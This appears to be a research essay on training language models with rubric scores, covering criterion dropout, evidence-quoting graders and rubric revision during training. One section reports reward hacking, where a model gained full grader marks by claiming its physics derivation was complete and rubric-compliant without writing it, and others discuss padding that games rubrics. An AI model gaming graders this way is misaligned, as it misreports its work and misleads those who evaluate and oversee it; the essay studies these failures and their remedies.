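In the science results at step 600, the model trained with 50% dropout met 55.9% of the criteria that asked for a comparison, while the model trained without it met 41.9%. For criteria about limitations, the figures were 64.8% and 52.4%. The difference was much smaller for criteria that asked for examples, at 63.4% and 59.5%. Comparing findings often requires synthesis, so dropout may have protected some of the more valuable content. But both models had declined from their peaks by then, so the model trained with dropout had lost less, not improved. With a model half the size, 50% dropout slightly lowered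 the figure for comparisons, from 35.5% to 34.5%. Nearly all the results come from single training runs.

Dropout can't correct a rubric that favors padding, because on average it rewards the same things as before. If an answer leads the others by *u* points on the full rubric, and each criterion has a probability *f* of being dropped, its average lead is

(1 − f) × u

The padded hospital answer led the brief one by 3 points. Dropping half the criteria at random reduces that lead to 1.5 points on average, but the padded answer still leads, and training rescales the scores anyway. Dropout adds noise, especially when a lead depends on a single criterion.

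Rubrics also contain redundant criteria. If three criteria express one requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. *Block dropout* groups similar criteria and drops them together, which raised Claude's later scores by another 0.8 to 2.8 points. But it keeps some strange criteria in use. For a question about the age at which children usually get an elbow injury, one criterion requires the answer to use each of two names for the injury at least twice. Both judges used rubrics, so a better score from Claude doesn't show that a reader would prefer the answer.

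### Demanding evidence for each point

Some models learn to earn points by describing an answer they have not written. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) first trained a model to imitate answers from a larger model that had seen the rubrics and was told to maximize its score. They then trained it on rubric scores. When they asked it for a physics derivation, the grader, Qwen3-32B, gave full marks to a response stating that the derivation was complete, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and that it met the rubric's criteria.

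After 600 training steps, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75% of the model's science answers. The researchers had the same grader mark these again, but told it to give no credit for an answer's claims about its own correctness and to quote supporting text for each point of content. A program then removed credit if the quotation was not in the answer or was only a heading. The new instructions alone lowered the model's average score from 0.830 to 0.422, and the program's check lowered it further to 0.404. This suggests the grader could usually tell such claims from content once warned, much as GPT-4 did with pseudo-profound sentences.

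The researchers prepared a second model by having it write its own answers while the larger model, which could see the rubric, supplied probabilities for each next word. After the same rubric training, regrading lowered this model's score only from 0.894 to 0.889. That comparison is less informative than it seems, because the researchers regraded only the 1.7% of the second model's answers that the search flagged, so the average could not have fallen by more than 0.017. In a separate test, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to look for evidence in every answer. The science scores for the 7-billion-parameter models were much closer in that test, at 0.829 for the second method and 0.815 for the first.

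Requiring the grader to cite evidence addresses its errors but doesn't address padding. The padded hospital answer would keep its points for staffing, equipment and hygiene, because a grader can quote all three. A strict quotation rule could even penalize synthesis, since a conclusion may depend on several paragraphs. The instructions for GPT-4o-mini allow for this by letting it cite the whole answer. Wang and colleagues used the stricter grading to check models after training, so their results don't show what a model would learn if it were graded this way throughout training.

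### Revising the rubric during training

Even an error-free grader gives no credit for a good point that the rubric leaves out. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) tried to fill such gaps during training. At each step, another model, o3-mini, compared answers from the model in training with answers from an earlier version, and turned differences that the rubric did not cover into about eight new criteria per question. The method improved on fixed rubrics by up to 8% across several tests, including AlpacaEval and held-out questions with human-written rubrics.

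In principle, this could discourage padding and reward unexpected insights. In one example, the question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric rewards only saying that limewater turns milky. One answer adds that the substance that forms is slightly soluble in acid, which is true but unnecessary. Another adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and the researchers think the rubric should reward this too. But sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so the new criterion would reward a false claim. Checking an unexpected point requires knowledge of the subject, and o3-mini can't always do it.

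The new criteria can also come only from differences between the two answers o3-mini is given, so a better idea that appears in neither answer will not become a criterion. Shan and Shao warn that when a rubric and a model change together, they can form a feedback loop in which the criteria drift. For example, if the model began adding more caveats and o3-mini favored them, the rubric could start to require caveats.

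*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) tries to prevent padding by discouraging unnecessary rubric criteria. It revises the rubric for each question and compares the versions using synthetic pairs of answers. Models trained with the revised rubrics performed better, but an LLM makes the comparisons and may misjudge answers it can't verify.

### Whether any remedy increases non-obvious content

None of these experiments measured whether training produced more non-obvious points. Goel and colleagues came closest because they built their rubrics around insights from published papers. In one example, the goal is to improve the instructions that language models receive for using software tools. About half the criteria cover features the goal does not mention, such as comparing successive versions to decide when to stop revising. The experts judged that the trained model's plans met 79.8% of the criteria, compared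 with 73.8% for the untrained model's.

But those percentages cover both the unstated features and requirements stated in the goal, and many competent researchers might have thought of the unstated features too. A plan also gets no credit for a good idea that the published paper lacked. Goel and colleagues deliberately left the researchers who set the goals to judge novelty.

For a direct test, several researchers could write plans for the same goals as the model, at the same length. Experts who did not know who had written each plan could then mark its sound ideas, and an idea would count as non-obvious if few of the researchers had included it. Counting the sound, non-obvious ideas in the model's plans before and after training would show whether it had learned to find more of them, or only to write more thorough versions of the plans most researchers would write.
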